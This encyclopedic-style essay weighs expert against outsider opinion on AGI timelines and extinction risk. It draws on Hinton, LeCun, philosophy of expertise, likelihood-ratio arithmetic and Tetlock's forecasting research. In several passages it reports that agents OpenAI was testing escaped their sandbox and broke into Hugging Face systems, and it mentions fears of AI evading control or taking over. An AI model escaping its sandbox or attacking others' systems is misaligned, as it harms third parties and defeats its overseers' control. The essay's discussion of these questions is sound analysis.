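# How much weight to give AI experts and outside commentators on AGI timelines and risk

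## What the question is and who the experts are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, although definitions differ and some also require physical skill. Machine-learning researchers, who study how computers learn from data, make predictions of when it will arrive that differ by decades. They disagree just as widely about whether such systems could destroy humanity or take control from it. Journalists, investors and politicians also argue about both questions. Few readers can check the technical claims themselves, so their views depend a good deal on whom they believe.

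Two interviews from the autumn of 2026 show how difficult it is to weigh expert opinion on AI risk. On 9 September the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he put the chance of AI killing everyone, perhaps within ten years, above 10%. Hinton replied that a 10% chance seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also thought it "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Three weeks later, Yann LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

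Each man has allies outside the field. According to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, the investor Michael Burry dismisses the doomsday talk and suspects AI companies of talking up their products before selling shares to the public. A Bloomberg commentary, which Insider.gr carried in Greek, leaned towards Hinton, arguing that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high.

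"Believe the expert" doesn't help a reader choose between Hinton and LeCun, because both are specialists in machine learning of about equal standing. Hinton is a computer scientist and cognitive psychologist (Wright, 2026, *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*) who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. He spent much of his career at the University of Toronto and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. LeCun was once a postdoctoral researcher under him, and the two shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI. LeCun later became chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Neither man made his name in forecasting, economics, security or the study of catastrophes.

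Hinton does not claim to have calculated his estimate. When an interviewer put it to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, Huang answered, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) pairs this reply with Hinton's remark to CNN a month earlier that such estimates amount to a "wild guess". Hinton has since told the Guardian that he is not predicting anything and gives a number only to convey that something extremely serious has a real chance of happening, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The two men agree that the figure is not a measurement, but disagree over whether a guess from someone with Hinton's knowledge is still evidence.

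Hinton has also attached his figure to different outcomes and dates. In December 2024 he put 10 to 20% on AI causing human extinction within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a discussion in which he gave 20% for catastrophic harm within twenty years. 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026) reports him saying that the window in which he expects the danger has shrunk from 30 to 50 years to ten or less. A 10% risk within ten years implies a yearly risk about three times as high as 10% within thirty. But the figures need not conflict, because he may have kept his estimate of the total risk roughly the same and brought it forward. How soon powerful AI comes and how dangerous it would be are different questions, and a single percentage doesn't show which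 answer has changed.

### Four questions that people run together

At least four questions sit inside the quarrel, and they call for different kinds of knowledge.

Predicting what AI will be able to do in the next few years calls for close knowledge of current systems: how engineers train them, how they perform on tests, and what laboratories have built but not yet released. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that today's AI, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces knowledge that people had already gathered (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Hinton points instead to agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Hinton sees this as a stark warning of what such programs can already do (NDTV Profit, *Godfather Of AI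 Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*). Another year or two of releases should settle much of this disagreement.

Forecasting when AGI will arrive draws on machine learning, the economics of investment, the supply of chips and electricity, the history of how technologies spread, and practice in putting probabilities on events. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton recalls predicting in 2016 that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years, which was a forecast about hospitals as well as software.

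Whether AGI would be catastrophic depends partly on how training shapes the goals a system pursues, which AI safety researchers study. It also depends on how much damage a hostile system could do and whether people could stop it, which are questions about security, biology and politics. Hinton's list of dangers includes engineered viruses, cyberattacks and AI that causes chaos by talking to people. He has training in psychology, which is relevant to the last of these, but he is not known as a specialist in virology or computer security. LeCun's reassurance also goes beyond machine learning. He blames the Hugging Face break-in on badly designed sandboxes (the sealed environments in which companies test their systems) and calls such incidents "totally preventable". He may be right, but whether companies racing one another will prevent them is a question about organisations, and skill in designing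 neural networks does little to answer it.

Economics, law and political science can estimate the benefits and drawbacks of an AI policy, but deciding what should be done also depends on how much risk people are willing to run, and no field has special standing on that. Hinton argues that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. The comparison works only if little is lost by staying out of the car, but opponents of a slowdown think much would be lost, because they expect large benefits from AI or fear that China would take the lead. Even people who share Hinton's alarm disagree about what to do. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Bengio wants limits on deploying models that could evade human control, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,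 wants a complete stop to training superhuman systems.

LeCun draws this kind of line himself. In remarks reported in TVN24's *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*, he says that AI's effect on employment is a matter for economists, not for the chief executives of AI companies. Yet in the same remarks he calls it absurdly stupid to think that AI will eliminate 20% of jobs, a judgement that by his own rule he should leave to economists. Specialists move from one question to the next without saying so, and an audience that accepts their authority on the first may go on accepting it on all four.

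### Whose opinions are at stake

Seven groups take part in the argument. Academic machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, and most have no product to sell, but few of them see the most advanced models before release. Staff at the leading laboratories, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do see them, but their salaries, and the shares they often hold, depend on their employer's success. Jacob Coxon, whose warning prompted Derbyshire's question, came from this group. He had worked for three years on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he resigned from Anthropic the day before Hinton's interview.

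AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, which is called alignment, and what could happen if that fails. They disagree widely about the danger. Yudkowsky thinks that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Surveys that include less prominent researchers also find a wide range of answers.

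Specialists in other fields, such as economists, security analysts, biologists and chip designers, understand parts of the problem. Huang, who is one of them, knows as much as anyone about the hardware AI runs on. That knowledge is useful for predicting when AGI might arrive but is of very little help in predicting what it would do afterwards. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that he has still put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero.

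Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually about politics and economics, and most have no specialist knowledge of AI. Commentators, such as Burry and most newspaper columnists, publish opinions on AGI without having trained or worked in a relevant field. The general public has the least technical knowledge of the seven groups, but the outcome will affect them and their votes influence what governments do.

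The groups of experts overlap. Hinton worked at Google for a decade, and LeCun runs a company. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The label "AI expert" is therefore not very informative without the person's field and the question being asked.

### Deference and weight

Deference means adopting another person's opinion, or moving towards it, because of who holds it rather than the reasons given. A reader who grows more worried because Hinton, a Nobel laureate, is worried has deferred to him, while one who does so after considering his point that humanity has never before made anything cleverer than itself has accepted an argument. Specialists also defer. In November 2026 Hinton told an audience that he goes to Christiano's talks, hears that an AI takeover could come within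 the next 18 months, and finds this terrifying. He planned to pass the message on to a group of government leaders that Friday. As La Nouvelle Tribune reports the remark, it contains no argument for the 18 months, so anyone persuaded by it is relying on Christiano's standing and Hinton's.

How far should a reader move? The weight of an opinion is the answer to that question, and probability theory gives it an exact form, the likelihood ratio. Take the chance that the speaker would issue a warning if the danger were real, and divide it by the chance that the same speaker would issue the same warning if it were not. The reader then multiplies the odds held beforehand by this ratio:

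odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader starts with a 5% probability that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. An expert would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. The ratio of those two probabilities is 2, so the expert's warning raises the odds to 2 to 19, or a probability of about 9.5%. A commentator would warn with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.45 if it were not. That ratio is only about 1.1, so the commentator's warning raises the same reader's probability from 5% to about 5.5%. The formula also gives the effect of silence from someone who had every chance to warn.

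| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Ratio for a warning | 5% becomes, after a warning | 5% becomes, after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Commentator | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 5.5% | 4.6% |

Suppose 2,000 situations look alike to the reader, but 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are safe. The expert warns in 60 of the dangerous ones and 570 of the safe ones, so only 60 of the 630 warnings are right. Most are false alarms, but a warning still nearly doubles the chance that a situation is dangerous, from 5% to about 9.5%. The commentator warns in 50 of the dangerous situations and 855 of the safe ones, so a warning raises the chance only to about 5.5%. The commentator's eloquence and confidence don't affect this calculation. Someone who always warns is equally likely to do so in dangerous and safe situations, which gives a ratio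 of exactly 1, so their warnings shouldn't change how worried the reader is.

The arithmetic is crude in that it includes the fact that a person has warned but leaves out the estimate that person gave. A reader who started at 50% would move up to 67% after hearing from an expert whose own estimate was 10%.

A more serious limitation is that all four inputs are invented, because nobody knows the real values. One can estimate a weather forecaster's ratio by comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed, but AGI has not yet arrived, so there are no outcomes against which to check forecasts of its arrival or its harms. People who disagree about whom to believe are disagreeing about these numbers, and much of the abuse they exchange amounts to a claim about them. Hinton says that Huang has a large financial interest in not slowing AI down, because he wants to sell more chips.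 LeCun says that chief executives gain by stressing the power of what they sell, and that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Each accusation implies that the person would say the same thing whether or not it was true. That charge is harder to make against Coxon, who resigned shortly before Anthropic's expected stock-market listing, because salesmanship is a poor explanation for a warning from someone who is leaving. His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that he is right.

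Four positions on how much weight AI experts deserve have serious defenders. Some hold that specialists' warnings and reassurances are much more accurate than anyone else's, so readers should defer to them and heavily discount outsiders. Others reply that being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its future, and that AI specialists deserve little more weight on that subject than other well-informed people. A third group would give machine-learning researchers the most weight on what AI can do, and economists, security specialists and others the most weight on its consequences. A fourth group thinks that outsiders who make the effort can judge the arguments directly, so it should matter much less who makes them.

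## The case for deferring to specialists and discounting outsiders

People rely on specialists for most of what they know about medicine, engineering and physics, and those who favour deference on AI see no reason to treat AGI differently. Someone who has spent twenty years training neural networks has seen evidence that a newspaper columnist has not, and knows how to interpret it, so the columnist's opinion should hardly matter once a reader has heard the specialist's.

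### Why trusting an expert can beat thinking for oneself

Hardwig (1985) gives the best-known philosophical defence of this position in *Epistemic Dependence*. He starts with beliefs he holds without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he would not live long enough to collect it for all of them. He doubts he could do it at all for relativity, because he struggled with first-year calculus.

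Suppose that Anna, a cancer researcher, has studied whether the drug laetrile cures cancer, and Ben has not. Ben has good reason to think that Anna did the research properly, although he couldn't understand her data. Hardwig argues that this makes it rational for Ben to believe her conclusion, even though his reasons are about her and not directly about the drug. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

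He then draws the stronger conclusion that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. If Ben insists on working the question out himself, he will end up with a cruder and less tested opinion than Anna's. Ben may raise objections, but Anna has to judge whether they are any good, and Ben may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still looks good to him.

Researchers depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data, and many of the 99 could not say where a given number in the paper came from. AI companies also divide the work on a large model among many teams, so even an insider's view of the whole rests partly on what colleagues report.

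Hardwig's argument for trusting an expert's opinion over a layperson's applies only where sustained inquiry is both necessary and effective for finding the answer. Research on cancer drugs clearly meets both conditions. It is much less clear that years of designing neural networks make anyone better at judging whether AGI would kill everyone, and a reader who defers to Hinton about extinction assumes that they do.

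Hardwig also lets a layperson refuse to defer when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument. He concedes that when the best experts disagree, the layperson has no method for choosing between them and must either suspend belief or decide on grounds that are not rational. Even so, a patient with two conflicting diagnoses shouldn't diagnose himself. On this view, the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun doesn't make a columnist any more qualified to judge AI risk.

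### Does an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

Hardwig leaves open what a layperson should do with reasons of their own. Linda Zagzebski, another philosopher, thinks that when a layperson recognises someone as an authority, that person's belief replaces the layperson's other reasons on the subject. Philosophers call this preemption. On this view, a reader who thought the danger 5% likely and accepts as an authority someone who says 10% should move to 10%.

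Laypeople can get more answers right by deferring to experts than by mixing in their own judgement. Suppose an expert and a layperson answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The expert is right 90% of the time, the layperson 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the expert will be right on 36 of those. A layperson who always follows the expert gets 90 right, while one who overrules the expert in a random half of their disagreements gets only 75.

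Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption. She treats an expert as an adviser whose word is one piece of evidence, often a strong one, to weigh with the rest. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, she warns that someone who has put aside all their own reasons has no basis for noticing that an expert is exploiting them. *Preemptive Authority* discusses a related difficulty, which is that it seems rational to doubt even trusted experts if they announce that it will rain millstones tomorrow. The paper lists Zagzebski herself among the philosophers who share that intuition.

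This is consistent with the arithmetic. The layperson in the example loses by overruling the expert at random, but would gain by overruling only in the six cases where the expert is wrong, if they could recognise them. A forecast of millstones is easy to recognise as wrong because everyone has long experience of weather. Many people find talk of human extinction just as absurd, but nobody has experience of machines cleverer than people, so that feeling is poor evidence here.

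Lackey's account suits the AI dispute better. Preemption works with one authority, or with several who agree. A reader who accepts both Hinton and LeCun as authorities would have to replace their own view with 10% and also with something near zero. If the reader treats them as advisers, both estimates can count, and the reader has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Choosing between Hinton and LeCun

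Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, a case Hardwig found hopeless. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A novice would find it hard to choose between Hinton and LeCun on AI risk using this evidence.

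A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because only experts can check many of its premises. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something by watching two experts debate. If one answers every point the other makes and the other leaves points unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority, and warns that quick and fluent answers may only show practice at debating.

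Hinton and LeCun have lately made their cases to interviewers and audiences rather than to each other, which makes their arguments harder to compare. LeCun says better sandboxes would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But his remark that today's AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge doesn't address Hinton's worry about later systems, and Hinton cites the break-in without showing that companies could not have stopped it. A careful novice can notice these gaps, although they don't show who is right.

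Agreement from other experts looks more promising, since Hinton has Bengio on his side and LeCun has Huang. Goldman shows that such support may be worth nothing. His reasoning uses likelihood ratios. When a second expert joins the first, the combined ratio is:

ratio for both = (ratio for the first expert's warning) × (chance that the second also warns if the danger is real ÷ chance that the second also warns if it is not)

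Both chances in the second bracket assume that the first expert has already warned. If the second expert simply copies the first, the two chances are equal, the bracket equals 1, and the second warning adds no evidence. The same is true if the second expert repeats the first's view only 40% of the time, but is as likely to repeat it when it is false as when it is true.

In the earlier example, one expert's warning moved the reader's estimate from 5% to about 9.5%. A second, independent warning of the same quality would raise the estimate to about 17%. If the second expert partly follows the first, and so also warns with probability 0.8 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it is not, the estimate rises to about 12%. If the second expert just copies the first, the estimate stays at about 9.5%.

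If Hinton repeated, without testing it, Christiano's estimate that an AI takeover could come within 18 months, then Hinton and Christiano should therefore count as one source for it. Bengio's agreement with Hinton may be worth more. Goldman accepts that a second expert who has checked the first one's reasons and found no flaws is a partly independent source. A newspaper reader can't easily tell whether Bengio did this.

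People at the same institution can come to share an opinion. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found that those at the leading companies regularly discuss AI that improves itself, and that their bosses encourage it. Academics described the opposite pressure. One said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". So ten worried researchers at one company, or ten unworried ones in one department, should count for much less than ten independent opinions.

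Credentials don't distinguish Hinton from LeCun, because their prizes certify the same skill in machine learning. In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson discusses an argument by Giubilini and colleagues that degrees, licences and peer review are not enough to establish who is an expert on questions of public interest. Giubilini and colleagues also advise would-be experts to admit uncertainty and disagreement if they want the public's trust. Hinton, who calls estimates of AI risk wild guesses, does better by that standard than LeCun, who says he isn't worried at all.

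Hinton's interests give somewhat less reason to doubt him than LeCun's do, because Hinton left Google and LeCun runs an AI company. Goldman takes this kind of evidence seriously, and cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. But he worries more about biases that run through a whole field, such as researchers habitually overstating their results to outsiders to win funding. A novice who compares two members of the same field will not notice a bias they share.

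Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. Anybody may later be able to check a prediction that only an expert can assess today. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, which ordinary people cannot predict now but will be able to see when it happens. Hinton's forecast about radiologists can now be checked, and it was wrong. The error should reduce confidence in his dates, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI could take control from people. Comparing the men's records would also require more than one failed forecast by one of them.

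The five tests leave the reader between Hinton and LeCun, leaning slightly towards Hinton on interests and slightly away from him on timing. Hardwig would recommend suspending belief, but carrying on as if the danger were zero would mean accepting LeCun's answer instead.

### Experts outside their own field

If specialists deserve deference because of what they know, they don't deserve it outside their subject. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skill to interpret it. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, is a standard example. He promoted vitamin C as a cure for cancer and the common cold, against the view of medical experts.

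People of Pauling's ability can fail to notice their mistakes outside their own field. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning point to the belief that critical thinking carries over from one field to another. It does so only partly, because using a skill well also requires familiarity with the subject, and less of it carries over the further experts move from their own field. Their errors are also hard for them to detect, since recognizing that they have misread a clinical trial takes much the same training as reading it correctly. A great chemist's lifetime of being right about chemistry also reassures him that he is right in other fields.

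Trespassing on another field is sometimes legitimate. Astrologers know things about astrology that other people don't, but anyone who understands science has good grounds to think their methods fail, and may dismiss their predictions. Ballantyne also allows an "easement", named after the legal right to cross someone else's land. In *Epistemic neighbors*, Watson (2022) describes this as letting experts venture into another field if a colleague from that field has tested their answer and thinks it sounds right. Hinton's fears about engineered viruses would carry more weight if he could name virologists who had checked them.

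Watson thinks Ballantyne is too suspicious of people who speak outside their field. Few people would say a family doctor is trespassing by telling patients that vaccines don't cause autism, even though the doctor isn't a virologist or epidemiologist. The doctor is passing on what the relevant specialists have found. An AI researcher who reports that biologists worry about engineered viruses is in the same position, but one who personally estimates the chance that such a virus kills everyone is no longer just reporting specialists' views.

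Watson also leaves out people with no relevant expertise. A political pundit who comments on public health has not left his own field, because he has none. Most newspaper columnists who write about AGI are in this group, and the reason to discount them is that they know less. Burry, by contrast, has real expertise in investment, which gives weight to his claim that AI companies are engaged in hype but not to his dismissal of the danger itself.

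Joshua DiPaolo is concerned with how trespassing harms the audience, whereas Ballantyne concentrates on the trespasser, who ought to lose confidence when he realises that he lacks the relevant expertise. According to Levy's summary in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), DiPaolo argues that experts have a social role, and that their status gives weight to claims that don't deserve it, which leaves other people worse informed. An uncle who lectures the family on politics does little damage, because nobody mistakes him for an authority.

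The remedy depends on whether the problem is overconfidence or borrowed authority. Hinton partly corrects for overconfidence by saying that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, though he then calls 1% "very foolish", which is itself a confident judgment. His disclaimer does less to correct for borrowed authority, since "Nobel laureate says 10%" reaches far more people than the disclaimer does. Huang's estimate of zero also raises the worry about borrowed authority, because people listen to the head of Nvidia about extinction when they would not listen to an ordinary chip designer.

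Being able to follow the AI literature may not be enough to justify a physicist or economist in trespassing on the field. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley accept that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but argue that they must also know how and to whom to defer. That means taking the field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously and being cautious in dissent. This is mostly know-how that comes from long experience, and trespassers almost always lack it. For example, an outsider could read every published paper on a training method without learning that the people who use it stopped trusting many of the results years ago.

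The condition also applies to machine-learning researchers who make claims about economics or biosecurity. It is demanding, and Hinton and LeCun probably both fail to meet it for some of their claims.

### What specialists have seen and outsiders have not

Part of the case for deference depends on how far evidence constrains what specialists can claim. Dunning's laboratory surveyed people about vaccines, climate change, genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. Those who distrusted scientists on these subjects tended to know little about scientific method, and to believe that scientists can say whatever they like and cite data for show. People who knew how the method limits what a scientist can claim were more deferential. This is only a correlation, but it is sound to give an expert's opinion more weight when the evidence could have forced the expert to reach a different one.

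Deference to AI researchers is much easier to defend on capabilities than on the risk of catastrophe, because experiments can test their claims about what a model can do. If an engineer at Anthropic claims that a new model can write a working compiler, colleagues can run the compiler and see whether it works. Very little constrains estimates of the chance of extinction. No result next month could force Hinton to lower his estimate to 3% or LeCun to raise his to 5%.

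Specialists at the leading companies are also better placed to judge capabilities because much of the evidence never reaches anyone else. They use models before release, and OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4. They also know which experiments failed. Unsuccessful studies are hard to publish even in academic science, as Levy notes, and companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose them.

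The gap may widen. Field and colleagues asked their 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. But the body of the paper gives a narrower count. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research, only half expected the models to stay internal, while a fifth expected public release and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. The summary figure is therefore best read as a broad expectation of growing secrecy.

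Their reasons were mostly commercial. Twelve mentioned that a public release would help competitors. Ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot also run experiments. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. But ten pointed out that holding a model back is expensive, because companies need revenue and have to impress investors.

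This private evidence may make insiders more worried. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to that automation through steady improvement, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. One former insider attributed the difference to having watched one objection to AI progress after another turn out to be false.

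Interviewees also gave less flattering explanations, saying that believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies and that companies have reason to exaggerate to investors. Former employees' views offer a rough way to tell the explanations apart, because these people have seen the private evidence and are no longer paid by the companies. The four in the study had mixed views about how clear the path was. Four people can't settle much, but overwhelming private evidence would probably have led them to agree with their former colleagues.

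The sample was not random either. The team invited 182 researchers, many of whom it found through professional contacts or by searching for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and 25 took part. People who have never thought about the subject are probably missing. The views are also a year old and predate the Hugging Face break-in.

Neither Hinton nor LeCun works at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so neither has routine access to what those companies are testing. Hubinger does, and Coxon did until September. Anyone who defers to specialists because insiders have better evidence should give more weight to people like Hubinger and Coxon than to Hinton and LeCun, at least on what the next generation of models will be able to do. Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk draws on that inside knowledge, but it also depends on guesses about politics, security and the behaviour of systems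 that nobody has built.

### Can a novice apply the tests at all?

All this assumes that a layperson can pick out the right experts. Levy argues that in the disputes that matter most, they can't. He finds that each of Goldman's tests calls for the expertise the novice lacks. A skilled lobbyist can outperform an honest scientist in debate. To discount a consensus as groupthink, a novice has to know how much the members of that field ought to rely on each other, and this varies even between branches of one discipline. Both sides can usually produce impressive credentials. A former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, for example, lent his name to the campaigns that cast doubt on established science. Each side also accuses the other of chasing money. When the experts dispute what happened in the past, their track records are no easier to judge than the original question.

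Levy concludes that a novice who uses the tests to settle a lasting dispute is doing something close to trespassing, and is just as unreliable. In his view, the tests let people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the professors they appoint, and someone who trusts a dissident website will trust its experts by the same reasoning. Both are applying Goldman's tests, but neither can use them to find out whose initial trust was well placed.

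If both sides can produce credentials, rebuttals and allies equally well, a novice will see those signs about as often on the wrong side as on the right one. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the signs shouldn't change anyone's view. The case of Hinton and LeCun largely supports Levy's argument, since the tests barely distinguished between them.

But Levy may go too far. As he says himself, the tests fail in lasting disputes partly because they have already settled the easy ones. They still distinguish a machine-learning researcher from a columnist on how a model works, and that is most of what the case for discounting outsiders requires. Small differences can also be informative. LeCun runs an AI company and Hinton has left one, which is weak evidence about who is right but doesn't settle the question.

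His objection weakens the case for deference more at an earlier step, when a reader has to decide which field the question of extinction belongs to. Levy holds that judging a field's boundaries itself takes expertise. Hardwig's Ben knew that cancer researchers were the people to ask about laetrile, but nobody has established in the same way that people who train neural networks are the ones to ask about humanity's survival.

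Levy would build better institutions of trust rather than train novices to choose between experts. He compares the problem to trade in growing cities, where buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller. Governments passed laws, and merchants set up trade associations and stock exchanges, so that a stranger's goods or credit came with some guarantee. He wants similar guarantees for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are more visible than charlatans. He admits this will be hard to do without giving governments or companies power they would be tempted to abuse.

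For AI, the obvious candidates are independent inspectors with access to unreleased models, and rules requiring companies to report what their internal systems can do. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured more transparency of this kind, but they disagreed over whether governments should set fixed limits. Inspectors could turn much of the private evidence about capabilities into evidence the public can rely on. They would be less help in assessing the risk of extinction, because someone would first have to decide which profession they should come from.

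## The case that AI specialists have no special authority over AI's future

An engineer who can design a car engine has no special ability to predict how many people will own cars in twenty years, or how many will die in them. Some critics of deference think the same is true of AI, and that readers should give Hinton's and LeCun's views on AGI about as much weight as those of any other well-informed person who has thought hard about the subject.

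### When experience makes judgement reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong. Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. Kahneman and Klein spent several years working out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, but report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed.

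Both think that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. They had seen enough sick babies to recognize the signs. This kind of skill develops only when the situation contains reliable signs of what will happen next and the person has had a good chance to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

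Reliable signs don't have to make the outcome certain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill still helps them win money over time. Share picking lacks reliable signs, because any public sign that a share would rise would already have raised its price. Confidence can't replace the two conditions, since an intuition without skill behind it can feel just as compelling as a skilled one.

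Much of the daily work of machine learning meets both conditions. A researcher who changes a training method can often see within days whether the model has improved, and she may do this hundreds of times. Her hunches about which changes will help deserve trust. Companies also release new models every few months, so she can compare them with what she expected. Her sense of what next year's models will do therefore deserves trust too, though to a lesser degree.

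AGI timelines do worse on both conditions. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, so nobody has practised predicting it, and the date depends on investment, electricity and law. But the conditions count less against short forecasts, such as AGI within two years, than against long ones, such as AGI in 2060, because researchers do get feedback over periods of roughly two years.

Forecasts about extinction fail the test completely, because if a reassuring one turned out wrong, nobody would be left to learn from it. Smaller incidents could in principle provide feedback, but Hinton and LeCun each took the Hugging Face break-in as support for his own view.

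Some feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Predictions about AI can also affect what happens. Researchers who expect rapid progress may join the companies and help bring it about, and a warning that leads to better safeguards will later look like a false alarm.

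Experts can also be skilled at one part of their job and poor at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor who is reliable on unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman thinks this is one reason professionals become overconfident, since they get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists fits this description.

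Kahneman and Klein, however, were writing about intuition. A researcher who estimates the date of AGI from chip production and spending is making a calculation that other people can check step by step. Kahneman and Klein's conditions do apply fully to Hinton's 10%, because he calls it a gut feeling.

### Tetlock's political experts

Kahneman and Klein consider long-range political forecasting hopeless, like picking shares, partly because of a study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, including economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. For almost twenty years, Tetlock asked them questions such as whether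 apartheid would end peacefully and whether Quebec would leave Canada.

Questions usually had three possible answers, and experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. A passage quoted by ayjay (2010) puts the number of predictions at 82,361, while *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts it at about 29,000. The larger figure probably counts the three ratings separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

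Tetlock scored calibration, which is high if events that someone calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. He also scored discrimination, which is high if someone gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every answer an equal chance, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everybody. When experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). Experts were also no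 more accurate in their own field than outside it, which is the most damaging result for deference. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that extra knowledge stops helping much at about the level of an attentive reader of good newspapers, and that the value added by a doctorate or a Nobel Prize is "disconcertingly close to zero".

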